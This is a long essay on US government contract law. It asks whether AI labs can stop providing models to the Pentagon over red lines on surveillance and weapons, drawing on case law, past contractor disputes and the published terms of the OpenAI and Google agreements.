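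The Federal Circuit's *Emily Malone D/b/a Precision Cabinet Company v. the United States* (1988) is the leading case on the modern duty to proceed, which was not the basis for either helium ruling. Malone had a contract to paint 265 houses at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia, and first had to finish one house to set the standard for the rest. The contracting officer inspected it in December 1983 but never clearly said whether he accepted it. He watched Malone carry on, paid the invoices and refused to say whether the standard had changed. In June 1984, with about 70 percent of the work done, he announced that he had never accepted the sample house. He eventually demanded that Malone strip the new paint and sand nearly every surface, rather than the roughly 15 percent Malone had been sanding. Malone refused, and the Air Force terminated the contract for default.

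A board of contract appeals upheld the termination because the Disputes clause obliged Malone to keep working. The appeals court reversed, holding that the officer's evasions amounted to a material breach, which discharged Malone's duty to perform and cancelled the default. Malone's remedy, three and a half years after the termination, was its conversion into a termination for convenience.

After the government asked for a rehearing, the Federal Circuit added a footnote to *Malone* limiting the ruling to the version of the Disputes clause in Malone's contract. The court left open whether a material breach excuses a contractor from continuing work if its contract contains the broader version, the predecessor of today's Alternate I. Defense buyers use Alternate I most, and they are the customers a lab is most likely to quarrel with.

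A breach must also be serious enough to justify stopping work. *Stone Forest Industries, Inc. v. United States*, decided by the Federal Circuit in 1992, concerned a contract to log fourteen areas of a national forest in California. When the company had cut about half the timber, a new wilderness law led the Forest Service to close four of the areas, which held 15.89 percent of the total. With some forty days left on the contract, an official telephoned to say that logging could resume in two of the four. The company did not resume. The Forest Service kept $356,763 of its advance payment as damages, and the trial court sided with the agency.

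The appeals court ordered a refund with interest. It held that a phone call could not undo a written closure and that the lost timber had to be counted together, not area by area. The judges declined to set a percentage at which a breach becomes material. They looked at the breach's nature and effect in light of how the parties had viewed, negotiated and performed the contract. They also considered its timing. In an earlier case, *Everett Plywood*, the Forest Service had withheld the last 6.5 percent of the timber after the buyer had cut about 93 percent, and the buyer still had to maintain the roads as promised.

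### Orders outside the bargain

A contractor can also refuse an order that has little to do with what it agreed to supply. The government commits a breach called a cardinal change when it alters the work so drastically that the contractor's duties become materially different. In *Edward R. Marden Corp. v. United States* (1971), an aircraft hangar collapsed during construction, allegedly because the government's design was faulty, and the builder had to rebuild it at roughly double the cost. The Court of Claims held that these facts, if proved, would amount to a cardinal change and allow the builder to seek breach damages, not just the price adjustment that the contract provided.

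The doctrine fits red lines badly because it concerns the work the contractor has to do, and hosting a model that sorts surveillance records is much the same work for a lab as hosting one that sorts invoices. A lab would have a better argument if an agency ordered it to retrain the model to remove its refusals, or to turn an office assistant into a targeting system. It would need that argument mainly in noncommercial contracts, since an agency cannot change a commercial contract without the vendor's agreement.

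### Asking a court before stopping

A contractor can ask a court for a ruling before it risks stopping work. Alliant Techsystems contracted with the Army in 1995 to dismantle 24,497 bombs, and the Army had an option to double the number. When the Army tried to use the option in August 1997, Alliant objected that the deadline had passed and that the Army was demanding the wrong delivery rate. The contracting officer rejected both objections on September 17 and ordered the company to start. Alliant sued the same day.

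The trial court ruled on October 31, the day the first delivery was due. It declared that Alliant had to do the work, but at a slower rate. Alliant still refused, and the Army terminated for default. On appeal, the Federal Circuit held in *Alliant Techsystems, Inc. v. United States* (1999) that the Army had not validly exercised the option, so the option imposed no duty on Alliant. But it also held that the Disputes clause had required Alliant to dismantle 1,550 bombs a month while the case was pending.

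The decision also helped contractors by rejecting the government's argument that they must finish the disputed work before they may sue. A contractor can therefore seek a declaration of its rights while performance continues, though judges and boards may decline such cases for practical reasons, as a Crowell & Moring article notes. In 2018 the Federal Circuit added that a contractor cannot seek a declaration when the only significant thing at stake is money. Under that rule, it vacated a finding of abuse of discretion that a fuel supplier had won in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Securiforce International America, LLC v. United States* (2016). A lab that wanted to stop a continuing use of its model would have more than money at stake.

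Alliant then asked for a rehearing, arguing that the basic clause covers only claims "arising under" a contract and so did not require it to work during a breach dispute. The Federal Circuit did not decide whether that reading is correct, because Alliant had never alleged a breach. Alliant had asked the court to interpret the option clause, and that request does arise under the contract.

Under that distinction, a lab that asks a court to declare that its contract forbids a use has to keep supplying the model until the court rules. If the lab instead alleges a breach, it has a respectable argument for stopping at once, but it would be stopping without a ruling to rely on.

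### A lab discovers forbidden surveillance

Suppose an agency buys access to a lab's model under an ordinary FAR contract with the basic Disputes clause. The contract forbids using the model to monitor people in the United States. A lab employee with a security clearance learns that analysts have been running Americans' location records through it. The lab switches off the service, and the agency terminates the contract for default.

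The government has to prove that it had grounds for default, which is easy once the lab has shut off the service, and the lab has to prove its excuse. A lab that hosts the model and keeps logs may have the prompts as evidence, but if the model runs inside an integrator's product, the lab may have only one employee's account or a newspaper report. The lab must also prove that the contract forbids the use. If the contract flatly bans monitoring people in the United States, this is a question of fact. If it bans only unlawful surveillance, the lab would have to prove that the agency broke the law, probably over the objection of the agency's lawyers. The lab would have a weak case if the misuse came from a single analyst who ignored the agency's rules and whom the agency disciplined.

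The evidence may also be secret. Judges can handle classified material, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep some facts out of court. The closest precedent is *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), which concerned the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Navy ordered from McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics in January 1988 under a contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The Navy terminated the contract for default in 1991. The companies argued that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology, but the privilege prevented them from proving it. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could not recover $1.35 billion it had already paid and that the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they said it owed them.

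If a court treated the lab's case the same way, whoever held the money would keep it. An agency that had paid in advance could not get its money back, and one that owed the lab for three months of service would not have to pay. Neither outcome would show whether the surveillance had happened.

Next the lab would have to show that the breach was material. The government would point out that it had made every payment on time and that the forbidden queries were a tiny share of the total. Judged by the proportions in the timber cases, that is a strong reply. The lab would answer that, under *Stone Forest*, courts consider what the parties bargained for. If the lab had refused to sign without the ban, had said so in writing, and had accepted a lower price to keep it, a judge could find the ban central to the deal. Concealment by the government would also help the lab, since the officer's evasions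 were decisive in *Malone*. The agency might also argue that the contract is divisible, so that misuse by one office does not excuse the lab from serving the others. Under *Stone Forest*, however, courts presume that a contract is indivisible unless it clearly separates its parts.

The lab also has to act quickly but not rashly. Under *Cities Service Helex*, a party must act on a breach reasonably promptly after discovering it. A lab that spends four months negotiating while the service runs may have chosen to continue the contract. Suing to make the agency respect the ban carries a similar risk, because the suit treats the contract as still in force. Northern Helex avoided this problem by sending an explicit written reservation of rights, explaining why it was still delivering, and suing before the government tried to terminate. A lab could do the same within days of discovering the breach.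 If it missed that chance and the agency later repeated the forbidden use, the lab could argue that the repetition was a new breach that gave it a new right to stop.

A court would not order the agency to end the surveillance. The trial court in *Alliant* ruled that it had no power to issue an injunction in a contract dispute. In an order in *Northern Helex Co* (1972), the Court of Claims likewise refused to make the government keep taking and storing helium for conservation, however great the need. The lab could ask for damages, but it would have trouble showing any, because the agency paid for the service and judges tend to treat harm to a company's reputation or its other business as too remote. In this dispute, material breach is mostly a defence that protects the lab from paying for a replacement and from having a default on its record.

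The wait for that defence can be long. Malone was vindicated three and a half years after the termination. Stone Forest filed its claim on June 17, 1986, according to the U.S. Claims Court (1991), lost there in 1991 and won on appeal the next year. The A-12 case was extreme. By 2009 the Federal Circuit was counting its latest opinion as the fourteenth in the dispute, and the parties settled only in 2014. *Alliant* is the encouraging exception, with a first ruling 44 days after the company sued. But that ruling depended on a few letters and a short clause, and a hidden use of a classified system would take much longer to prove.

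### Whether a lab can safely stop

The best case for stopping rests on Federal Circuit decisions. *Malone* held that a material breach ended the duty to perform even though the contract contained a Disputes clause, and *Stone Forest* repeated that the injured party may discontinue performance. If an agency signed a use ban and then secretly broke it, its conduct would be closer to the bad faith in *Malone* than to a dispute over specifications. The basic Disputes clause does not expressly mention breach claims, and the court has twice declined to extend the duty to proceed to every dispute. On this view, a lab that has logs and a clear ban, and that gives prompt written notice, has a sound legal right to switch off the model.

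The case against stopping work is the legal risk, beginning with *Alliant*. Nearly every argument over a red line can be recast as an argument over what the contract means. The agency will say that its project was intelligence analysis, not surveillance, and that a disagreement about a word arises under the contract, so the lab must keep working. Alternate I or GSA's rule on supplier agreements would strengthen that position. A lab that stops work and turns out to be wrong bears the whole loss. *Bruner & O'Connor Construction Law* quotes a Michigan court's warning that the decision to terminate is "fraught with peril", because a party that ends a contract without good grounds is itself in breach. The warning came in a 1957 case that a dry cleaner lost after it stopped paying for a neon sign because the sign's owner was slow to clean it. In the 1970s the Navy obtained court orders that kept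 shipyards working during disputes.

The second view is the better guide for a company deciding whether to stop work. The right to stop exists, but it is reliable only when the ban is specific, the lab itself holds the proof, and the contract contains the basic Disputes clause. If any of these is missing, the lab would do better to send a reservation of rights and ask for a quick declaration, as Alliant did, while using any technical controls the contract allows to block the forbidden queries. If the contract does not allow such controls, the lab will be supplying the disputed use while it waits.

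## Four contractors that refused or threatened to refuse

Few contractors have openly refused to keep working for the US government. Two shipbuilders tried in the 1970s, and each time the government went to federal court to keep the yard working. In 2018 Google announced that it would let its contract for a Pentagon AI project run out, and nobody sued. In June 2025 Elon Musk said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then changed his mind within hours.

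### Newport News and the nuclear cruiser

In December 1971 Newport News Shipbuilding, a Virginia yard owned by the conglomerate Tenneco, agreed to build three nuclear-powered cruisers for the Navy. The contract gave the Navy an option to order a fourth, CGN-41, at a ceiling price of $86.4 million. According to GAO (1977), Congress's audit office, the two sides later moved the deadline for using the option to February 1975 and raised the ceiling to about $101 million. By then inflation had reached double digits. In December 1974 the company sent the Navy eleven reasons it considered the option invalid. The Navy rejected them all and ordered the ship on January 31, 1975.

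The quarrel was mostly about money and time. *CGN 41* (Klinkhamer and Pence 1978), a case study by two naval officers, reports that the Navy would accept a ceiling of no more than $100 million, while the company wanted $125 million and 19 more months. Newport News calculated that it would lose $38 million on the Navy's terms. It also had commercial customers. During 1975 its daily workforce on new Navy ships fell from 14,005 to 12,674, while its workforce on commercial work rose from 1,213 to 3,021. The Navy's supervisor at the yard blamed this shift for much of the delay on Navy ships.

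On August 25, 1975, Newport News told the Navy that it would stop all work on the cruiser in two days. The Justice Department sued on August 29, asking for specific performance, a court order that makes a party do what it promised. Judges grant it only when money would not make up for the loss. The government argued that the Navy vitally needed the cruiser, that nobody could calculate the damages, and that no other American yard was qualified to build a nuclear surface ship.

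The judge did not have to rule on that request because the lawyers negotiated a deal during a recess in that day's hearing, and the court adopted it as an order. Newport News had to resume work at once and continue for a year, which the parties later extended to two. The Navy had to pay the yard's costs plus 7 percent, and both sides had to negotiate contract changes in good faith.

The yard got better terms after the two-day stoppage. Under the option, it would have borne any costs above the ceiling, apart from agreed adjustments for inflation, whereas under the order it earned a margin on whatever it spent. By December 1976 the Navy had paid $34.3 million.

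In October 1975 senior Navy officials told their chief lawyer to stop negotiating. In July 1976 the company asked the court to suspend its duty to work. The same day the deputy defense secretary, William Clements, arranged for Gordon Rule to take over the talks. Rule was a Navy procurement official who had publicly blamed the Navy's contracts for its disputes with shipbuilders. He reached an oral agreement with the company on August 20. The agreement kept the higher ceiling, moved delivery to August 1980 and gave the yard more protection against inflation, at an estimated cost to the government of $48.5 million.

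Rule's superiors insisted on reviewing the agreement before he signed it. Rule expected them to block it, so he signed it at 6 p.m. on October 7. At 8:22 the next morning, his superiors told him by letter that he had no authority to sign. He gave Newport News a signed copy anyway, and the Navy revoked his appointment before noon.

In March 1977 the district judge held the government to Rule's agreement and dismissed its suit. He found that the government had "totally failed to meet its obligations to negotiate in good faith" while benefiting from the yard's continued work. In 1978 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, reversed the decision. It held that once a dispute is in court, only the Attorney General can settle it for the United States, and the Attorney General had not approved Rule's agreement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.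 In a later opinion, available on Justia, the Fourth Circuit accepted that the Attorney General has this power but added that it does not cover settlements that violate civil laws.

Neither ruling decided whether the option had bound the company. The yard finished the cruiser, which joined the fleet in October 1980 as the USS *Arkansas*. The appeals ruling still matters to any supplier that stops work and ends up in court, because an agreement with a Pentagon official would not end the lawsuit unless the Justice Department accepted it too.

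### Litton and the assault ships

Litton Industries owned Ingalls Shipbuilding, which leased a yard at Pascagoula from the State of Mississippi. Ingalls had two large Navy contracts, one from 1969 for nine amphibious assault ships, which land marines by helicopter and landing craft, and one from 1970 for 30 destroyers. The Navy cut the first order to five ships, and costs on both contracts far exceeded the ceiling prices. Litton demanded hundreds of millions of dollars for design changes and late information that it blamed on the Navy.

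In April 1976 the Pentagon offered to settle under Public Law 85-804, a statute that lets the government amend a defense contract without getting anything in return. The Navy valued the offer at $239 million, while Litton expected to lose $543.4 million on the two contracts. Litton considered the offer unfair, and on June 23 it notified the Navy that it would stop work on the assault ships on August 1, alleging that the Navy had breached the contract. That summer Newport News also threatened to stop work on an aircraft carrier, the *Carl Vinson*.

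The Justice Department asked a federal court in Mississippi for a permanent injunction requiring Litton to finish the ships. Stolarow (1978), in *The Secretary of the Navy's Proposal to Use Public Law 85-804*, a GAO statement to Congress, gives the terms that followed:

- On August 3, 1976, the judge issued a preliminary injunction that barred Litton from stopping work. He made it conditional on the Navy advancing the yard's actual labor and material costs for nine months.
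- In November he set the Navy's share at 91 percent of costs.
- In April 1977 he extended the injunction over the government's objection, and he did so again in October.
- In November 1977 both sides asked him to lower the rate to 75 percent, and he agreed.

The government had asked for an injunction, but it soon appealed the terms of the one it got because the judge was making the Navy pay more than the contract's ceiling price. The Navy paid $199.3 million at the 91 percent rate and, by May 1978, another $54.3 million at the 75 percent rate. These figures imply that, even under the injunction, Litton covered about $38 million of its own costs over those 21 months.

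The two sides settled in June 1978, while the appeal was pending. Litton was by then claiming $1.088 billion, and the Navy's analysts valued the claim at $312 million. The Navy agreed to raise the contracts' ceilings by $447 million, including $182 million in relief beyond the analysts' valuation. In return, Litton dropped its claims and accepted an expected loss of $200 million. The last of the assault ships joined the fleet in May 1980.

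The Navy paid the extra $182 million because its other options looked worse. The ships were too far along to move to another yard. The state owned the yard, so the Navy could not buy it from Litton. Taking over part of the yard would have disrupted the destroyers, and the Navy feared that by suing to make Litton finish, it had given up its right to terminate for default. GAO's 1983 report *The 1978 Navy Shipbuilding Claims Settlement at Litton/Ingalls Shipbuilding* projected that Litton would recover its entire expected loss of $200 million and earn about $15 million in profit. GAO believed that a 1979 law barred the Navy from paying that profit.

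The two shipyard cases may not carry over to an AI lab. Both orders predate the Contract Disputes Act, under which a government claim against a contractor starts with the contracting officer, so an agency might find it harder today to go straight to a district judge. A judge might also consider money an adequate remedy when another lab sells a similar model.

The conditional order in *Litton* could nevertheless help a lab. Courts are very reluctant to order the government to stop using something it has bought, but when the government asks a judge to make a contractor work, the judge can attach conditions. The condition in *Litton* was payment. A lab could instead ask the judge to ban the disputed use while the case runs. Support for this idea is weak, because the case settled before any appeals court ruled on even the payment condition, and judges usually hesitate to restrict military operations.

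### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to use computer vision to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. Most of its staff learned of the work only in early 2018, and Gizmodo made it public in March. More than 3,000 employees soon signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned.

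Google's managers described the work as non-offensive and put its value at about $9 million. Internal emails obtained by reporters showed they had hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. On June 1, 2018, Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later, Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

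Google kept working until the contract ended, so there was no breach. The Pentagon did not sue Google or bar it from other contracts, but some officials were angry. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the top US military officer, told a Senate committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military.

Project Maven continued without Google's AI tools. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. By the end of that year Palantir had taken a leading role. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Claude later reached classified networks through this product. Google enforced its own red line, but there is little public evidence that its departure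 slowed the program.

Google returned to military work over several years. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. In December 2022 it was one of four companies that won shares of the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion in total. It deleted the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, then signed its prototype agreement with the Pentagon that July. In December 2025 its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for its staff.

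The red line lasted less than seven years, and by then the employees who forced Google to adopt it had lost much of their influence. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In 2018 Google was competing for scarce AI researchers, and the contract it stood to lose was small. By 2025 its rivals were selling to the military, and staying out would have cost Google much more.

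### SpaceX and the Dragon spacecraft

On June 5, 2025, during a public argument with Musk over a budget bill, President Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions of dollars would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied on X that, because of this statement, SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. A few hours later, after an X user urged both men to cool off, Musk called this good advice and said SpaceX would not decommission Dragon.

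Dragon was then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying crews to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner had taken two astronauts there in June 2024 but returned without them after thruster problems, and they came back on a Dragon nine months after their launch. NASA's only other option was to fly astronauts on Russia's Soyuz. Its contracts with SpaceX for crew flights were worth about $5 billion.

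Musk had no evident legal ground for threatening to retire Dragon. The government has the right to end contracts for convenience, so a president does not breach them by talking about ending them. Retiring Dragon would have put SpaceX in default. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, called for the government to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act, but the administration did not try to.

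The *Washington Post* reported that in the following days NASA and Pentagon officials asked rival companies how soon their rockets and spacecraft would be ready. In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a government review had found most of SpaceX's contracts too important to cancel. Trump's threat therefore failed for much the same reason as Musk's. Dragon carried NASA's next crew to the station on August 1. SpaceX won no new terms, and its largest customer now had a reason to look for other suppliers.

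### Why only Google got out

Google declined to renew its contract, and Musk threatened to switch off a service. Newport News suspended work and defended this as a refusal to sign, arguing that the option had never become a binding contract. Litton also planned to suspend work, alleging breach. Litton did not formally terminate its contract, so none of the four cases tests the route that OpenAI has described for its own Pentagon agreement.

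| | Newport News, 1975 | Litton, 1976 | Google, 2018 | SpaceX, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of exit | Suspension | Threatened suspension | Non-renewal | Threatened switch-off |
| Contract stage | Early construction | Mid-construction | End of term | Service in progress |
| Substitutes | None for this type of ship | None that was practical | Several companies | Russia's Soyuz |
| What was at issue | Money | Money | Principle | A political quarrel |
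| Did supply stop? | For two days | No | Yes, after nine months' notice | No |
| Result for the contractor | Costs plus 7 percent | $447 million settlement | Left without legal penalty | No gain |

How close a contract was to ending best predicted whether the supplier got out. Google was the only one of the four whose obligations were about to end, and the only one that left. Timing matters because a court can enforce a promise a company has already made but has little basis for ordering it to make a new one.

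Google could leave easily because other companies could do the work, but for the same reason its departure changed little. The shipyards were nearly irreplaceable, which helped the government argue for an order to keep them working but also forced the Navy to pay them more. A lab that is hard to replace should likewise expect more bargaining power and a harder fight to leave.

In the Newport News case, the government's main arguments for an order compelling the supplier were national security need and the lack of another yard. Project Maven was also a military program, but it was still experimental, and the Pentagon had time to find another company.

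Both shipyards wanted money, so the Navy could settle by paying part of what they asked, and a judge could keep the ships under construction by making the Navy pay the bills while the case ran. Payment would not satisfy a lab that objects to how its technology is used, so the shipyards' success is little evidence that a lab could win a ban on surveillance by the same means. None of the four cases combines an objection of principle with a supplier that the government would struggle to replace, as the Anthropic dispute does.

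We can't tell from four cases which of these features mattered most, because the features varied together. Google differed from the other three in contract stage, available substitutes and motive. The two shipyard cases are also barely independent, since they involved the same Navy, the same inflation and some of the same officials within a single year.

The selection is also skewed because all four disputes were famous. A company that doesn't bid, or quietly lets a contract lapse for reasons of conscience, rarely makes the news, so non-renewal probably succeeds more often than one case in four suggests. The sample also leaves out suppliers that the government compelled to produce, such as the chemical companies that made Agent Orange during the Vietnam War.

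## What is known of the AI labs' own agreements

Google got out of Project Maven by letting a contract expire. The AI labs' newer Pentagon agreements could include better exit terms, because most of them appear to fall outside the FAR, which leaves those terms open to negotiation. It is hard to establish whether any lab negotiated a right to leave. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its terms, reporters have quoted two clauses of Google's, and no published account describes a termination clause.

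### The documents

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four prototype awards on July 14, 2025, giving little detail beyond the $200 million ceilings and a general aim to build AI agents for national security work. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. HigherGov, which compiles federal contract data, lists it as a fixed-amount prototype OT from June 2025 worth up to $1,999,999, about one percent of the announced ceiling. HigherGov also shows that the possible end date moved from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027. Unless a later amendment has moved it again, that is the first date on which OpenAI could leave simply by declining to continue.

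The public can see few OTs. The journalist Jack Poulson reports that they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, because they are outside the FAR. The Trump administration has also begun to close anonymous access to the main database that listed them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is using OTs more. In March 2025 Hegseth made them a default way to buy under the department's software program, according to *DoW Other Transactions*, a guide by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government. The public therefore learns about the labs' terms mostly from company statements, leaks and lawsuits.

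The largest release came from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, through which The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the four prototype deals, many of them heavily redacted. The documents show that, besides providing access to a model, all four labs agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on where the technology is heading, forecast the risks of their own products and take part in tabletop exercises. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 adds company engineers who help military staff use the system and who may work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. If OpenAI left, it would withdraw engineers and advice as well as software.

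The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the companies' agreements differ, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks.

Congress seems to know little more. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in a July letter to Hegseth that the department had ignored earlier requests and disclosed almost nothing about its classified AI agreements beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She requested the agreements' full texts and asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

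### What an OT can say about leaving

An OT has no standard termination clause. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) advises officials to agree with each company on when and on what conditions either party may terminate, how much notice it must give, and how to work out what one side then owes the other. This advice is not binding, but it allows for both sides to have a right to terminate, whereas a FAR contract gives only the government a general right to do so.

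The department's examples of why a company might want that right are commercial. A company that shares the cost of a project may find that the technology will not earn enough to justify further investment, or the government may fail to act on time. None of the examples involves a company objecting to how the military uses its product. But the department also tells its officials to assume they may do anything in the government's interest that no law, regulation or executive order forbids. An official who wanted a lab's model badly enough could therefore give the lab a right to leave over a red line.

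Where a company may terminate, the department recommends that the agreement also cover what the government gets in return, such as repayment of its investment, or software created during the project and a licence to use it. Under those terms, a lab that had adapted a model for military work could have to hand over the adapted model if it left. The department also suggests that officials consider giving the government a right to change the terms without the company's consent. If a lab accepted a broad version of that right, the government could remove the lab's red lines.

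Disputes follow no set procedure, because the Contract Disputes Act does not apply to OTs. The parties can write their own procedure, with steps for escalating a disagreement, deadlines for raising it, and defenses that a company loses if it waits too long. Even if they don't, a lab can still sue. Training slides from the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025) list the Tucker Act, which allows contract claims against the United States, among the laws that cover OTs. The Public Contracting Institute expects the Court of Federal Claims to hear such cases and the agency boards to lack jurisdiction. That court mostly awards money, as it does in FAR disputes.

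The Contract Disputes Act lets agencies demand that a contractor keep working during a dispute. It does not apply to OTs, which helps a lab that wants to stop work. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal article on military AI contracts, Trope concludes that Google would probably have put itself in material breach under standard FAR and defense clauses if it had stopped work on Project Maven during a dispute. An OT imposes no duty to proceed unless the parties write one in. Without such a clause, a lab facing a material breach by the government could rely on the ordinary rule that it may stop.

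Government lawyers can restore the duty to proceed by adding a single sentence to the agreement. A lab's exit terms may also disappear when a project succeeds. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon can make a production award without another competition, either as an OT or as a FAR contract. If it chooses a FAR contract, the Contract Disputes Act applies, and the lab has to renegotiate its right to leave when its model is already in use.

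### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI published excerpts from its classified agreement on February 28, 2026, the day after it signed, and announced additional language on March 2 after a public backlash. The central term lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Most of the limits that follow repeat rules that already bind the government.

The published text bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Warren points out, no law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The limit therefore applies only where the department's own rules already require human control.

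OpenAI says that it supplies the model only through the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic thinks this distinction makes no difference, because a weapon could rely on a model in the cloud.

The surveillance terms changed more. The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could have allowed monitoring under some constraint. The March addition bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

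Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the March wording. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which may make the ban depend on how the government reads those laws. Because of the word "intentionally", the ban may also not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of other work. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign smuggling ring from phone records and the answer profiled forty people in Ohio, the department could say that nobody intended to watch them. To terminate for breach, OpenAI would have to prove what the analyst intended, and the government would hold most of the evidence.

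In comments that thezvi reprints, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tested the contract's text by reading it as a hostile government lawyer would. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the contract cites, defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications, so running purchased location records through a model would not count as surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" both suggest ongoing activity, so those words would not cover a single query for people in Tulsa who had visited a mosque and booked a trip to New York.

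That reading is strained, because the March language expressly names commercially acquired data, and courts avoid interpretations that leave a contract's words without effect. Carson also thought the addition was an improvement if applied in good faith, because the law currently lets intelligence agencies analyze such data freely. The addition is the clearest case of OpenAI's published terms forbidding something the law allows.

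OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. In Washington Technology, Tillipman found limited support for this in the excerpts, which give a date for Directive 3000.09 but not for the surveillance statutes, and lack a phrase such as "as in effect on" a given day. Most of the legal opinions thezvi collected rejected the claim. The weapons limit is especially vulnerable to later changes because the dated reference to the directive appears in a sentence about testing and verification, while the sentence on human control refers to whatever department policy "requires", with no date. If the department relaxed its policy, it could argue that the contract had frozen only the testing rules.

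Asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, OpenAI replied that "as with any contract" it could terminate. Under an ordinary FAR contract, that would be misleading, given the duty to proceed. OpenAI did not say what type of agreement it had signed, but the released documents strongly suggest it is an OT. The Intercept describes the February 27 deal as the latest version of the 2025 prototype agreement, which HigherGov lists as an OT.

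OpenAI's claim is therefore probably closer to the truth than it would be under the FAR. Under ordinary contract principles, a party can end an agreement after a material breach. No procurement regulation automatically removes that right, but the agreement itself might. Tillipman notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its notice, cure and dispute terms, and any of these could delay an exit or require the company to keep providing service in the meantime.

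A right to terminate for breach also covers only what the government has promised. The written limits help OpenAI because, as Tillipman explains, the company could not normally sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it can treat the same conduct as a breach of its own contract. Unlawful surveillance or deliberate tracking with purchased data would give OpenAI grounds to leave. A lawful autonomous weapon probably would not, even though the company lists directing autonomous weapons among its red lines.

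In September an OpenAI spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement bans using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. He attached no qualifications. If the signed text is that plain, OpenAI has more grounds to leave than its published excerpts suggest. But the company chose those excerpts to reassure its critics and had good reason to include its strongest wording, so the excerpts are the better guide to the agreement.

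### Google and the May 2026 agreements

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The news site The Information first reported the terms, and other outlets then quoted parts of them. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the two sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

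Contract drafters normally write "shall not" to forbid something. "Should not" reads as a recommendation, and "not intended for" describes a purpose without promising anything. The closing condition weakens the sentence further, since mass surveillance with appropriate oversight would seem to satisfy it. A lab that wanted to leave over a breach of this sentence would first have to persuade a judge that it contains an obligation.

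Under the agreement, Google also has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. This wording does not forbid Google to leave, since a company can lack any say over a military operation and still have a right to end its service on notice. But it would help the government's lawyers if Google suspended Gemini because it disliked a particular operation, since suspending service mid-operation looks much like a veto.

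Google also conceded more than OpenAI on technical controls. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", which is a fair description of the quoted text.

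Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to terms similar to Google's, which Google could cite in its defense along with the legal and business risks of refusing. Anthropic was the only lab to refuse, and President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using its products.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names them as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the startup Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The announcement gives no contract terms. Officials stated one aim relevant to exit, to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier.

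The published OpenAI and Google terms differ, so the Pentagon does not impose identical wording on every lab. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight texts match, and whether the department gave any of the companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. If it did, a lab's red lines depended on the Pentagon's attitude toward the lab as well as on policy. No contract wording published so far from the May group contains an unqualified ban like the one Anthropic wanted, although OpenAI's spokesman described its agreement as having one.

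### Who can switch the model off

A lab with weak contract terms may still have a strong practical position if it runs the model itself. OpenAI says it does this through the safety stack on its cloud deployment, and that its security-cleared staff stay involved. If so, it could presumably cut off the whole service as well as block single requests, though it has not said so. But a cloud provider or the department may control the servers.

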